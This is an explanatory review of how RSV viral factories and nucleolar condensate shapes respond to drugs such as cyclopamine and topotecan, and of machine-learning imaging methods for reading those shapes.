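RSV is the main cause of severe lower respiratory infections in children. It multiplies in the cytoplasm, where infected cells develop condensates called inclusion bodies or viral factories. In *Functional organization of cytoplasmic inclusion bodies in cells infected by respiratory syncytial virus*, Rincheval, Lelek and colleagues (2017) tested whether viral RNA is made in these condensates. They silenced the cell's own genes with actinomycin D, which does not stop the viral polymerase, and then labeled new RNA with 5-EU. The signal appeared only in the condensates, and it disappeared when the team added AZ27, an inhibitor of the viral polymerase.

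Two viral proteins, N and P, are enough to form a basic factory. Basse, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *In vitro liquid-liquid phase separation induced by respiratory syncytial virus proteins and RNA* that a third protein, M2-1, makes condensation easier, while unassembled molecules of N prevent it. M2-1 also helps the polymerase finish its copies. Rincheval and colleagues found M2-1 concentrated with new viral messenger RNA in small granules inside the factories. A day after infection, 47 of 85 factories had these granules, and those factories were nearly three times as large in cross-section as the rest.

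When the team blocked the polymerase in cells with artificial factories, the factories remained, but M2-1 spread evenly through them and the messenger RNA signal disappeared. The arrangement inside a factory therefore gives more information about RNA production than the factory's presence does. It is also harder to see, because about 41% of the granules were smaller than 300 nanometers, roughly the limit of an ordinary light microscope. Antibodies against N or P stain only the rim of the factories, probably because they cannot get inside, whereas a fluorescent tag on N lights up the interior.

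Other RSV drugs act on the factory's material. Cyclopamine, a plant compound, normally blocks Smoothened, a protein in a signaling pathway that guides embryo development. Bailly, Richard and colleagues (2016), in *Targeting human respiratory syncytial virus transcription anti-termination factor M2-1*, found that it stops RSV through a different mechanism. Five years later, Ralf Altmeyer and colleagues reported that cyclopamine and a modified version, A3E, harden the factories. When the team bleached part of a factory in treated cells, the fluorescence did not return, which means the proteins had largely stopped moving. The factories also became less round, but their area did not change, so measuring size alone would have missed the effect.

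Both compounds reduced the virus in the lungs of infected mice. Cyclopamine causes fatal birth defects, which rules it out as a medicine. Altmeyer told BioWorld, in *Condensate drugs block RSV replication in vivo*, that a preliminary study had found no such defects with A3E at the doses tested. Changing one amino acid in M2-1 made the virus resistant to both compounds, which Altmeyer called genetic evidence that M2-1 is a key part of how the compounds work.

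In *Hardening of Respiratory Syncytial Virus Inclusion Bodies by Cyclopamine*, Diot, Richard and colleagues (2023) then rebuilt simple viral factories in uninfected cells. With N, P and M2-1 present, bleached P recovered about 70% of its fluorescence within a minute, but only 10% when cyclopamine was added. The drug had no effect when the team left out M2-1 or used the resistant version of it. These cells contained no viral polymerase, so the hardening cannot be a by-product of halted viral RNA production.

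How the drug acts on M2-1 is less certain. M2-1 normally exchanges P for RNA, and in a test tube cyclopamine interfered with that exchange. But Diot and colleagues did not detect direct binding with any of the several methods they tried. They suggest the drug may bind weakly and note that it dissolves poorly in water. In purified mixtures, at a dose 15 times as high, cyclopamine also slowed P somewhat without M2-1, so its effect may not depend entirely on that protein.

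It is also unclear whether hardening is what protects the mice. *Defining basic rules for hardening influenza A virus liquid condensates* points out that nobody had shown hardened RSV factories inside the animals. The researchers did check for this with influenza, by giving mice nucleozin, a drug that hardens influenza condensates in cultured cells. They found enlarged condensates in the lungs within two hours.

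EDP-938 acts on the N protein and interferes with the formation of factories rather than hardening them. The review *Respiratory syncytial virus* reports that, in a trial with 115 participants, it lowered the amount of virus in the noses of deliberately infected volunteers. For EDP-938, smaller or missing factories might indicate the drug's strength better than any change inside them.

### Whether shape measures function

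A close match between the dose-response curves for condensate shape and RNA production could have several causes. The drug may lower RNA production, which then changes the shape, as appears to happen with actinomycin D. It may rearrange the condensate, which then lowers RNA production, as Schmidt and colleagues propose for oxaliplatin. Or it may cause both effects separately.

Separate effects are hard to rule out with cyclopamine. If the drug keeps M2-1 attached to P, it could both harden the viral factory and leave the polymerase without a protein it needs. Hardening would then be a good sign that the drug was working, but not the reason the virus stopped multiplying.

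Experiments that change one component at a time are more informative. *Anticancer drug development against ribosome synthesis and the nucleolus* cites work in which researchers depleted Pol I without a drug and caps still formed, so losing the enzyme is enough to produce the shape. Depleting Pol I also changed other nuclear bodies and the arrangement of the genome.

Researchers have tested the reverse for speckles, whether changing their structure affects their function. In *Dynamics of RNA localization to nuclear speckles are connected to splicing efficiency*, they depleted SON and SRRM2 together, which reduced the average number of speckles from 18.8 to 3.3 per cell. They concluded that speckles help to splice the RNAs that gather in them. This supports the idea that the structure matters, although SON and SRRM2 might also assist splicing outside speckles.

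Even if shape follows function reliably for known drugs, an unknown drug that produces the same condensate shape may have a different target. For example, blocking either transcription or splicing produces rounded speckles. A dose-response curve can help narrow the possibilities. If a new compound produces caps at 50 nanomolar but inhibits purified Pol I only at 10 micromolar, it probably acts somewhere else. Equal potencies would be weaker evidence that it acts on Pol I, because two unrelated effects can have similar IC50s by chance.

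A better test uses cells with a drug-resistant version of the suspected protein. If these cells keep their normal shape at the same dose, that protein is very likely involved. The M2-1 mutation had this effect with cyclopamine, though Diot and colleagues found that one change in P also gave resistance. Resistance can therefore identify a set of interacting proteins without showing exactly where the drug binds.

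Measures that do not use images have similar limits. *A nucleolar stress gene signature enables quantitative scoring across multi-omics contexts* introduces a score based on the activity of genes associated with nucleolar stress. Its developers call it an "associative metric" and do not expect it to change in step with other signs of disturbance.

### General toxicity

A drug might also change the nucleolus simply because it is killing the cell. Dying cells make less RNA, so the shape and RNA curves could match even if the drug had no specific effect on ribosome production.

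The Potapova screen gives this explanation some support. Most hits also lowered the cell count (the Pol I inhibitor BMH-21 halved it), and the 24-hour treatment left plenty of time for indirect damage. But blocked ribosome production should itself slow growth, so a low cell count cannot show which problem came first.

Other results from the screen suggest that toxicity is not a complete explanation. Many toxic drugs left nucleoli intact. Palbociclib, abemaciclib and ribociclib, which block kinases that drive cell division, were not hits, whereas broader inhibitors that also block CDK9 were. Interfering with the cell cycle is therefore not enough to break up the nucleolus. General damage also would not easily explain why drugs with different targets produce such different shapes.

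The time courses also suggest a direct effect. Caps formed within an hour of treatment with CX-5461, too soon for slow damage to explain them, and cells rebuilt their nucleoli once the team washed out flavopiridol. However, an indirect cause, such as a temporary energy shortage, could also affect the nucleolus quickly and then pass.

Virologists deal with a similar problem by dividing the dose of a drug that kills half of the cells by its IC50 against the virus. For A3E, the ratio was consistently above ten, so cell death probably doesn't explain its effect on RSV. The same comparison is less straightforward for nucleolar drugs, because a cell that cannot make ribosomes will eventually stop growing or die. Taking images in the first few hours and testing cell survival in the same wells would separate a drug's effect on the nucleolus from cell death better than a single measurement after a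 day.

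## The flower shape and the enzyme TOP1

When the Princeton researchers screened a panel of drugs with Deep-Phase, three anticancer drugs gave unexpected results. Two produced caps, and the third, topotecan, produced a shape that matched none of the classes the tool was trained on.

Princeton University does not name the two cap-forming drugs but suggests that they may affect the nucleolus in ways researchers had overlooked. Caps can have more than one cause, so researchers would need further tests to show whether either drug acts on Pol I itself.

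Topotecan, a treatment for ovarian and lung cancer, gives the nucleolus a shape the team named the flower. The GC surrounds the DFC in a normal nucleolus, but in a flower this arrangement is inverted, with the two layers still in contact. Caps also bring DFC material to the surface, but the material collects with the FC in a few compact bodies. "No one's seen this flower morphology before," Brangwynne said. His laboratory had already made inverted nucleoli by depleting the small RNA U3, but Pol I seemed to keep working in those cells.

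A screen can miss a shape like this if its categories are too coarse. Gafko, Hollandi and colleagues (2025), in *Establishment of an imaging-based screening pipeline*, treated HeLa cells with 1,172 approved drugs for six hours. They then used machine learning to sort the cells by the location of certain ribosome-building proteins: in the nucleolus, elsewhere in the nucleus or in the cytoplasm. Ten drugs passed a strict cutoff, and none belonged to the same chemical family as topotecan. The categories suited the team's aim of finding drugs that interfere with ribosome production. But a nucleolus whose layers had changed places could have counted as normal, and the layers would have been hard to see at 10× magnification.

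### How TOP1 relieves twisting strain

Topotecan blocks DNA topoisomerase I (TOP1), an enzyme that relieves twisting strain in DNA. The two strands of DNA wind around each other about once every 10.5 base pairs, and a polymerase has to separate them to copy them. Unless the polymerase rotates around the DNA as it moves, the helix becomes overwound ahead of it and underwound behind it.

Overwinding and underwinding build up quickly on a ribosomal gene. The copied part is about 13,300 base pairs long, so a polymerase has to get through nearly 1,270 turns of the helix, and it usually passes about nine turns every second. Many polymerases copy the same gene at once, so the overwinding ahead of one can cancel some of the underwinding behind the one in front of it, but probably not all of it.

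According to *Dynamic Effects of Topoisomerase I Inhibition on R-Loops and Short Transcripts*, TOP1 removes the strain by binding to the DNA, cutting it, letting it rotate in a controlled way and resealing the cut. TOP1 cuts only one of the two strands, so the other holds the DNA together.

*Topoisomerases and cancer chemotherapy* describes how the tail of Pol II's largest subunit binds TOP1 and activates it when the tail carries phosphate groups. Pol I has no such tail, but *The SR Protein B52/SRp55 Is Required for DNA Topoisomerase I Recruitment* mentions that TOP1 binds to it as well. The same paper notes that yeast with a faulty TOP1 gene have abnormally packed ribosomal DNA. *Dynamic localization of DNA topoisomerase I and its functional relevance* reports that fluorescent TOP1 in fruit flies was concentrated in the nucleolus, with bright spots that might be FCs.

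### How topotecan traps the enzyme

Topotecan is a modified form of camptothecin, a plant compound. *Camptothecin induces protein-linked DNA breaks via mammalian DNA topoisomerase I* (1985) explained how camptothecin works. The drug had no detectable effect on pure DNA. With TOP1 also present, single-strand breaks appeared immediately, each with a TOP1 molecule attached to one of the broken ends. The drug had blocked the last of the four steps, leaving the enzyme stuck to the DNA it had just cut.

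The trapped TOP1 can still come loose and reseal the DNA. The damage becomes permanent when a polymerase, or the machinery that duplicates DNA before cell division, runs into it. The collision can break both strands. Researchers generally think the breaks formed during DNA duplication are the ones that kill cancer cells.

A cell treated with topotecan therefore has at least three problems: TOP1 no longer relieves strain, trapped enzymes obstruct the DNA, and some of them lead to lasting breaks. There may also be a fourth, because *Targeting Ribosome Biogenesis in Cancer* cites a test-tube study suggesting that camptothecin inserts itself into DNA and disrupts Pol I without involving TOP1. This is hard to reconcile with the 1985 experiments, which found no binding to pure DNA, though the conditions may have differed.

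### Producing the flower without topotecan

To find out which of these problems mattered, Đonlić examined cells that had lost TOP1. These cells also formed flowers, even though they had no TOP1 to get trapped on their DNA and contained no drug that might act on something else.

| Possible cause of the flower | With topotecan | After loss of TOP1 |
|---|---|---|
| No TOP1 activity | Yes | Yes |
| TOP1 trapped on DNA | Yes | No |
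| Breaks from collisions with trapped TOP1 | Yes | No |
| Topotecan acting on another target | Possibly | No |

The comparison also helps distinguish the effect of losing TOP1's activity from the effect of losing the protein itself. Topotecan stops TOP1 from working but leaves it in the cell, so the flower shape probably results from the lost activity.

Etoposide traps topoisomerase II on DNA and causes breaks, much as topotecan does with TOP1. *A nucleolar stress gene signature enables quantitative scoring across multi-omics contexts* reports that colon cancer cells treated with etoposide for 24 hours had less precursor rRNA, but their nucleoli looked almost normal. The team stained both fibrillarin and nucleophosmin, so an inverted DFC and GC should have been visible. Other work has found caps after etoposide treatment, so the drug's effect on shape seems to vary.

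Still, losing TOP1 causes damage of its own. In *Topoisomerase 1 prevents replication stress at R-loop-enriched transcription termination sites*, researchers lowered TOP1 levels in HeLa cells without disturbing the cell cycle. The cells accumulated R-loops, stretches where new RNA sticks to the DNA it was copied from. They also copied their DNA more slowly, producing pieces 30–40% shorter than usual in 20 minutes. Adding an enzyme that destroys RNA attached to DNA largely restored the normal speed.

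R-loops could therefore contribute to the flower, particularly in the nucleolus, where cells make so much RNA. If the same enzyme also restored normal nucleoli in cells without TOP1, R-loops would be a likely cause. Staining for DNA breaks would also help. Gafko and colleagues did this for some of the hits in their screen, using an antibody against a marker that forms around double-strand breaks. Flowers in cells without the marker would be further evidence that the shape doesn't depend on broken DNA.

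### Less precursor for the large subunit

According to *Deep Learning of Functional Perturbations from Condensate Morphology*, blocking TOP1 reduces the amount of precursor RNA for the large ribosomal subunit and impairs its processing, so the RNA isn't cut properly. Since the GC seems to need large-subunit RNA to form, a shortage could plausibly change its relationship with the DFC.

Part of the shortage may arise while Pol I is still copying the gene. Zhang, Wang and Liu (1988), in *Involvement of DNA topoisomerase I in transcription of human ribosomal RNA genes*, gave camptothecin to HeLa cells. The cells quickly stopped making the long rRNA precursor and started again once the drug was gone. Most of the trapped TOP1 on the ribosomal genes lay within the part that Pol I copies. The team found no trapped TOP1 on the human ribosomal genes in mouse–human hybrid cells, where those genes are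 inactive. TOP1 therefore seems to work mainly on active genes.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how many polymerases were active along the gene. The number was almost as high as usual near the start but fell steadily toward the far end. This would affect the two ribosomal subunits unequally, because polymerases that stop partway are more likely to have copied the 18S sequence, for the small subunit, than the 28S sequence, for the large one. The 18S sequence ends about 5,500 units from the start of the gene, and the 28S sequence ends at about 13,000.

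A simple model shows how large the difference could be. If half of the polymerases drop out over every distance h, the fraction that reaches position x is:

f(x) = 2^(−x/h)

The values of h in this table are invented.

| h (units) | Reach the end of 18S | Reach the end of 28S | Complete 28S for each 18S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 83% | 64% | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 68% | 41% | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 47% | 16% | 0.35 |

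In the last row, the cell loses about half of its 18S sequences but more than four-fifths of its 28S. That loss would leave the cell short of large-subunit RNA even if the cutting machinery worked perfectly. But the Princeton group also reported faulty processing, so lost polymerases probably explain only part of the shortage.

It is less obvious how TOP1, which works on DNA, could affect the cutting of RNA. Timing is one possible link, because much of the processing begins while Pol I is still copying the gene. RNA attached to a stalled polymerase may fold incorrectly or fail to bind the proteins that should act on it. RNA caught in an R-loop would also be harder to process.

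TOP1 may also have a more direct connection to RNA. One team found 36 proteins attached to it, 24 of which take part in RNA metabolism. These include nucleolin, which binds new rRNA and helps assemble the proteins needed for its later processing. Finally, the effect could be indirect. TOP1 also assists Pol II, which makes both the messenger RNA for ribosomal proteins and small RNAs such as U8, so losing TOP1 might leave the nucleolus short of the proteins and RNAs it needs.

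### Blocking cleavage, then transcription

If poor rRNA cleavage and low RNA production together cause the flower shape, other ways of causing both should produce it too. The Princeton group tested this by blocking rRNA cleavage and then transcription, which reproduced the flower.

The first step can move the layers by itself, and how they move depends on which cuts fail. The GC separated from the DFC after treatment with flavopiridol, which blocks nearly all the cuts. The DFC moved to the outside of the GC after the loss of U3.

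Stopping transcription in a normal nucleolus would produce caps. But after the first step, the nucleolus still contains uncut RNA, which cannot mature and leave as usual. This RNA may keep the DFC and GC in contact, in their inverted arrangement, while the supply of new RNA runs out.

The order of the two steps should matter. If researchers stopped transcription first and waited a couple of hours, most of the existing RNA would finish processing and leave. Blocking cleavage after that would affect little RNA, so ordinary caps would probably form.

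In the model that follows from this experiment, the layers of a nucleolus depend on both how much rRNA it contains and how far the cell has processed that rRNA. The table compares the flower with other changes to the nucleolus.

| Condition | rRNA production | rRNA processing | DFC and GC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Normal | Normal | GC surrounds DFC |
| Pol I blocked | Very low | Little new RNA to process | DFC merges into caps at the edge of the GC |
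| One hour of flavopiridol | Continues | Nearly all steps blocked | GC separates from DFC |
| U3 depleted | Seems to continue | Some early cuts slowed | DFC surrounds GC |
| TOP1 blocked or lost | Less large-subunit precursor | Faulty | Flower: in contact but inverted |

The amount of RNA alone would not easily explain the middle rows, where Pol I is still active but the layers have moved, and processing alone would not explain why also blocking transcription changes the result. The amount and state of the RNA could both act through surface tension.

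The experiment shows that the combination is enough to make a flower, but it does not prove that losing TOP1 works the same way, because two treatments can produce the same shape through different mechanisms. If the two treatments share a cause, cells that lose TOP1 should begin to accumulate uncut RNA before their rRNA production falls far. Measuring both in the same cells over several hours would test this. A harder but more convincing test would be to restore normal cleavage in cells without TOP1 and see whether the flower disappears.

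### Earlier results with camptothecin

Researchers already had good evidence that blocking TOP1 interferes with rRNA. *Role of DNA topoisomerase I in the transcription of supercoiled rRNA gene* (1987) reported that camptothecin sharply reduced the copying of ribosomal genes on twisted DNA in an extract from rat breast tumor cells. At 150 micromolar, the drug stopped nearly all of the copying, along with TOP1's activity. This result and the HeLa experiments a year later made transcription look like the main problem.

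Burger, Mühl and colleagues (2010) reached a different conclusion in *Chemotherapeutic Drugs Inhibit Ribosome Biogenesis at Various Levels*. They treated human sarcoma cells with increasing doses of 36 drugs, then supplied radioactive phosphate for an hour to label new RNA. Three hours later, they separated the RNA by size. A drug that blocked transcription left little label in the full-length precursor. One that blocked early processing left the precursor intact but reduced 32S, an intermediate that leads to the 28S RNA of the large subunit. One that blocked only late processing reduced the finished 18S and 28S RNAs.

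Ten drugs blocked transcription, seven blocked late processing and only four, including the TOP1 inhibitor camptothecin, blocked early processing. The camptothecin result is a clear forerunner of the Deep-Phase paper's finding, 16 years later, that TOP1 inhibition lowers the level of large-subunit precursors and impairs their processing.

Later reviews repeat the result, but not all add independent evidence. *Ribosome Biogenesis and Function in Cancer* says that camptothecin affects early processing more strongly than transcription. *Treating hematological malignancies with drugs inhibiting ribosome biogenesis* includes a table adapted from Burger's, with a plus for processing and a minus for transcription. The minus is probably too strong, because Zhang's group saw production of the precursor stop, and Potapova and colleagues found significantly less new RNA in cells after ten hours in camptothecin.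 Differences in dose, cell type and treatment time may explain why the dominant effect seemed to vary between studies.

Burger's images also suggest that camptothecin was unusual. The other three drugs that blocked early processing, the kinase inhibitors DRB, roscovitine and flavopiridol, all arranged fibrillarin into necklaces. Camptothecin instead moved it into spots and caps, like the drugs that block transcription. This combination is roughly what one would expect from a drug that disturbs both processing and transcription.

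Some of those caps might have been flowers. In both shapes, fibrillarin moves to the outside of the GC, and someone sorting images into known categories could easily have classed a flower as a cap. But the cells, treatment times and stains differed, so camptothecin may have produced real caps in that experiment. Burger and colleagues did not test whether the drugs acted on ribosome production directly and wrote that many of the effects were probably indirect.

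The Potapova group came close to the same finding in 2023. Camptothecin lowered their nucleolar normality score, though less than the Pol I inhibitor CX-5461 did. Topoisomerase inhibitors made up a far larger share of the hits in their screen than of the library. None of the four kinds of stress they described was a flower, but without a stain for the DFC they could not directly see the boundary that changes.

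The Deep-Phase study adds the flower shape itself and a cause that doesn't depend on a drug. The older human-cell experiments all used camptothecin, so they could not easily separate the loss of TOP1's activity from the damage done by trapped enzymes. The two-step experiment also connects the RNA defect to the arrangement of the layers, which the earlier work did not do. It is fair to say that the study discovered a role for the TOP1 enzyme in rRNA processing, although camptothecin's effect on processing was already known.

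### TOP1 and nucleoli in plants

Three months after the Deep-Phase paper appeared in *Cell*, a study of thale cress also linked TOP1 to the organization of the nucleolus. In *Arabidopsis epigenetic factor AS2 mitigates nucleolar stress and promotes flat leaf development*, Nakagawa, Iwakawa and colleagues (2026) studied AS2, a protein that helps leaves grow flat. AS2 gathers in small bodies at the edge of the nucleolus, next to the ribosomal DNA. Plants without working AS2 have only mild leaf defects, but a second problem can make their leaves threadlike.

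The team tested 2,209 compounds, mostly natural products and their derivatives, for this effect. Eight had it, including camptothecin and a close relative. Camptothecin was too toxic for detailed work, so the researchers switched to a milder version, 10-hydroxycamptothecin. At 0.2 micromolar, about half of the mutant plants grew threadlike or shrunken leaves, while more than 95% of normal plants looked healthy. At 0.5 micromolar, more than half of the normal plants grew threadlike leaves too.

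Like the Princeton group, Nakagawa and colleagues compared the drug's effects with those of losing the enzyme. Thale cress has two TOP1 genes. In plants that already lacked AS2, disabling *TOP1α* produced the same threadlike leaves, but disabling the other gene did not. Both the drug and the *TOP1α* mutation also changed the form and arrangement of the AS2 bodies. Plants with defects in other nucleolar proteins show similar changes.

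The researchers confirmed the drug's target with a gene from *Ophiorrhiza pumila*, a herb that makes camptothecin and has to tolerate it. Mutant thale cress that carried the herb's version of TOP1 grew fewer threadlike leaves when given the drug. The leaf defect is therefore unlikely to come mainly from an effect of the drug unrelated to TOP1.

The plant study supports the broader idea that nucleoli need TOP1 to keep their normal organization, but it doesn't test whether faulty rRNA cleavage is the reason. The team did not check whether the DFC and GC were inverted, and AS2 bodies have no direct counterpart in human cells. The study also shows that some consequences of losing TOP1 depend on how the cell responds. Plants without AS2 and TOP1α no longer grew threadlike leaves when the team also disabled SRIW1, a protein that helps plants react to nucleolar stress.

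## Other machine-learning methods for reading nucleoli

Deep-Phase needs cells with fluorescent nucleoli, and its training requires a list of known shapes. Other groups have built methods that avoid one of these requirements or that analyze the whole cell instead of only the nucleolus.

### Holograms instead of fluorescent tags

In *Detecting material state changes in the nucleolus by label-free digital holographic microscopy*, Zorbas, Soenmez and colleagues (2024) located nucleoli by how much they delay light. Their microscope splits a beam in two and sends one half through the cell. The halves interfere when they meet again, and a computer uses the pattern to calculate how much each point in the cell delayed the light. This gives a map of optical thickness, which is the cell's height multiplied by its refractive index, a measure of how strongly a material slows light. Nucleoli are dense,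 so they appear as bright peaks. The equipment is an adapter for an ordinary laboratory microscope.

The team trained U-nets, neural networks that mark which pixels belong to an object, to find nucleoli automatically. The training images came from HeLa cells with a DNA stain and a fluorescent tag on fibrillarin, so the method needs fluorescence only for training. The team trained the networks on two-thirds of 75 fields of view, each with about 15 cells, and tested them on the rest, rotating the split until every field had been used for testing.

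The averages agreed closely with fluorescence, which gave 2.39 nucleoli per cell and a mean area of 23 square micrometers. A second set of images, taken by a different scientist more than two years later, gave consistent results. Counts for single cells were less reliable, with precision above 64% for counts of one to three nucleoli, compared with above 83% for counts of one to four on fluorescent images. Overcounts and undercounts cancel out in an average, so a method can get the average right while miscounting many individual cells.

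The networks outline nucleoli but do not classify their shapes. To compare treatments, Zorbas and colleagues instead took the optical thickness at the center of a nucleolus and subtracted that of the nucleoplasm beside it.

| Treatment | Nucleolus | Optical thickness |
|---|---|---|
| DRB or roscovitine | Necklaces | Lower |
| Loss of the ribosomal protein RPL5 or RPL11 | Altered structure | Lower |
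| Actinomycin D or CX-5461 | Caps | Higher |
| Blue light on cells with a light-sensitive protein that clumps | Turns from liquid to gel | About 9% higher in medium light, 32% in strong light |
| Latrunculin A, which dismantles the cell's actin skeleton | Smaller and rounder | Higher |

This number separated the two cap-forming drugs from the two necklace-forming drugs, but the evidence for the caps is weak. Their p-values were 0.038 and 0.030 without correction for multiple comparisons, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for four drugs. The necklace results were much stronger (p < 0.0001). The 9% rise in medium light was not significant, so the claim that thickness tracks the degree of gelling rests mostly on the strong-light result.

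A rise in thickness also has several possible causes. If the cell is equally tall at both points, the measure is roughly:

Δ = (n₁ − n₂) · h

Here n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indexes of the nucleolus and the nucleoplasm, and h is the height of the nucleolus. A hypothetical nucleolus 4 micrometers tall with an index difference of 0.02 gives a value of 80 nanometers. If it becomes rounder and reaches a height of 5 micrometers, the value rises 25% to 100 nanometers with no change in the material. Something similar may explain the effect of latrunculin A. Zorbas and colleagues suggest that the nucleus becomes rounder when the actin skeleton collapses and puts more pressure on the nucleolus.

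The method is most attractive for living cells. The team photographed cells every 30 seconds for three hours after adding roscovitine, and the changes in the hologram matched those in a fluorescent channel. The beads of DRB-treated nucleoli also showed up clearly, so training a shape classifier on such images seems feasible. A flower-shaped nucleolus would probably be harder to recognize, because optical thickness does not show which layer is the DFC and which is the GC.

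### Three-dimensional shapes without class labels

In *Interpretable representation learning for 3D multi-piece intracellular structures using point clouds*, Vasan, Ferrante and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for Cell Science in Seattle kept the fluorescent tag but did not use class labels. They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The first compresses each nucleolus into a short list of numbers, and the second rebuilds the nucleolus from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy, so the list has to retain the main features of the shape, without anyone naming them in advance.

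A cell often has several nucleoli, so their shapes are hard to capture in a single description. Vasan and colleagues therefore represented them all as one cloud of points on their surfaces. The second network rebuilds a signed distance field, which gives every point in a surrounding box its distance from the nearest surface, with a sign showing whether the point is inside or outside. The same description works for one large nucleolus or ten small ones.

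Orientation is another problem, because rotating a nucleolus does not change its shape. The first network produces a set of arrows that rotate with the nucleolus, and the team kept only their lengths. An arrow with coordinates (3, 4, 0) becomes (−4, 3, 0) after a quarter turn, but its length is still 5.

The team trained the model on 11,814 human stem cells with tagged nucleophosmin, which marks the granular component of the nucleolus. The main difference the model found among cells with a single nucleolus was elongation, while among the rest it was the distance between the pieces and their relative size. The team also sorted cells by the size of the nucleus, which grows as a cell approaches division. Typical cells with small nuclei had many nucleolar fragments, and those with large nuclei had a few big nucleoli, as biologists would expect. Average volume and surface area did not show this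 change clearly.

For the drug test, the researchers treated stem cells with 16 drugs at fairly low doses and photographed them after two hours. The sample was 1,025 cells, with 140 controls that received only the solvent. The researchers measured how easily the model's numbers could separate treated cells from controls, then repeated the calculation on shuffled data to estimate how often an equally good result would occur by chance.

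The point-cloud model distinguished seven of the 16 drugs from the controls. Networks that used plain outlines of the nucleoli detected only two, actinomycin D and staurosporine, and CellProfiler's hand-designed measurements missed staurosporine. The point-cloud model also detected the drugs before the team had adjusted it on any of the drug images, so it had not simply memorized that experiment. But the images came from the same laboratory and stem-cell line, which makes this an easier test than images from a new laboratory would be.

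The seven detected drugs do not necessarily all act on the nucleolus. Staurosporine and torin-2 were killing cells. Paclitaxel and nocodazole lock cells in division, when the nucleolus normally disassembles. Jasplakinolide acts on actin, and other work has linked it to larger nuclei. Roscovitine, the most interesting of the seven, caused no change that the researchers could see at 10 micromolar, and Zorbas and colleagues used five times that dose to produce necklaces. The model may have detected the start of the same effect. But Vasan and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of the cell and nucleus also influences the model's numbers, so the nucleolus may not be the only thing that changed. The model did not necessarily fail on the nine drugs it didn't detect, because none of them visibly altered nucleoli.

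The method captures less than Deep-Phase in one respect, because it describes only the surface of the GC, on a grid 32 points wide, and not the other layers. It could therefore miss a drug that swaps the DFC and GC without changing the GC's outline much. Vasan and colleagues suggest combining several tagged structures in one distance field, which the method would need to do to recognize a flower.

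### Condensed nucleoli and the immune system

Some cancer drugs cause immunogenic cell death, meaning they kill cells in a way that alerts the immune system. The dying cells release ATP and other danger signals and display the protein calreticulin on their surface, and immune cells learn to attack the rest of the cancer. Measuring all of these signals for thousands of drugs is expensive, so Cerrato, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based classification of anticancer drugs reveals nucleolar condensation*, looked for a sign visible under a microscope.

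They first stained bone cancer cells with the Cell Painting dyes and trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to distinguish cells given transcription inhibitors from untreated cells. It was wrong about 8% of the time on samples that the voting trees had not been trained on. The most useful measurement came from the dye that marks RNA, but the next nine came from plain transmitted-light images, so the team switched to a neural network that needed only those images. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the network's output highlighted the nucleoli, which were more compact in treated cells.

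An early version of the network, trained mainly on actinomycin D, misclassified methotrexate as a transcription inhibitor and cisplatin as inert. Cerrato and colleagues corrected both errors by adding more drugs, more cell types and a class for dead cells. The final network was 86% accurate on validation images and 87% accurate on its training images. The small gap suggests it had not just memorized the training set.

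The study groups drugs very differently from Deep-Phase. Its Cell Painting experiment put drugs that produce different nucleolar shapes in one class: CX-5461 and BMH-21 (caps), DRB and flavopiridol (necklaces), and topotecan (flowers). This makes sense in a search for any loss of transcription, but such training doesn't require the network to preserve the differences between the shapes.

The team next tested 274 drugs that affect DNA or RNA and sorted them by four measurements: cell death, DNA damage, new RNA and condensed nucleoli. The drugs fell into four groups, which the team named after typical members.

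| Typical drug | DNA damage | Loss of new RNA | Condensed nucleoli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxorubicin | Yes | Yes | Pronounced |
| Cisplatin | Marked | Partial | Weak |
| Etoposide | Marked | Little or none | Little or none |
| Aclarubicin | No | Usually | Usually |

Ten of the 14 drugs in the cisplatin group inhibit TOP1, and their partial effect on new RNA fits the earlier results with camptothecin. Some of the weak condensation scores may have come from flowers, but the layers are not distinct enough in unstained images to tell.

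To test whether condensed nucleoli predict an immune response, Cerrato and colleagues treated mouse cancer cells with drugs in a dish, injected the dying cells into healthy mice as a vaccine, and later injected live cells of the same cancer. Aclarubicin, which does not damage DNA, protected all ten mice in the first trial. In a second trial with ten mice per drug, CX-5461 left all ten free of tumors, BMH-21 and bisantrene five each, and plicamycin four. The tumor-free mice resisted the same cancer again but not an unrelated melanoma, as expected from a specific immune response. CX-5461 protected the most mice in the second trial, but it caused some early DNA damage, so its result is less clear evidence that protection doesn't require such damage.

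Condensed nucleoli correlated very strongly with protection (r = 0.94), while DNA damage showed no significant relationship. But the calculation used only ten points (nine drugs and an untreated control), so the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.99. The team had also chosen several of the drugs because they condensed nucleoli. Cell death was another of the strongest correlates of protection. Condensation could well be a useful sign of lost transcription, which begins before most of the immune signals, without itself affecting the immune system.

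In the last part of the study, the researchers tried to predict condensation from chemistry alone. The image network labeled 2,968 compounds, of which 3.8% condensed nucleoli, and a second network learned to predict those labels from 116 chemical properties. On 654 other compounds, the second network had a median AUC of 0.89, meaning it ranked a compound that condensed nucleoli above one that did not 89% of the time.

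Only about 30 of those 654 compounds were positive, so false alarms are a problem, as they are for rare cell shapes. A cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would produce about 62 false hits. The labels came from the image network, not from immune tests, so the network's errors carry over to the predictor. When the team applied the predictor to about 320,000 compounds, the top candidates were rich in anthracyclines and topoisomerase II inhibitors, the families that include most known triggers of immunogenic cell death. This is reassuring, but it does not show that the method can find new families.

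### Looking at the whole cell

Cell Painting dyes show the nucleus, RNA, actin, mitochondria and several other parts of the cell. Nucleoli are visible in the RNA images, but von Coburg, Wedler and colleagues (2025) write in *Cell Painting PLUS* that nobody had yet analyzed them as a separate compartment in this kind of test. The standard method also often records two dyes in one channel to save time, commonly pairing RNA with the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes where cells make many proteins.

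Cell Painting PLUS gives each dye its own channel. The researchers stain the cells, photograph them, wash out most of the dyes and stain again. They tested 13 active compounds and two inactive ones at eight concentrations for 48 hours in four human cell lines. Eight of the 894 measurements they made described nucleoli. Three of these covered the number of nucleoli and five covered their form.

Even this small set showed clear effects. The mTOR inhibitor rapamycin changed the number of nucleoli in three cancer lines at the lowest dose tested, 3 nanomolar. It had no relevant effect in the fourth line, kidney cells that had stopped dividing. Latrunculin B, which is related to the actin drug in the holographic study, raised the number of nucleoli in breast cancer cells and lowered it in the kidney cells.

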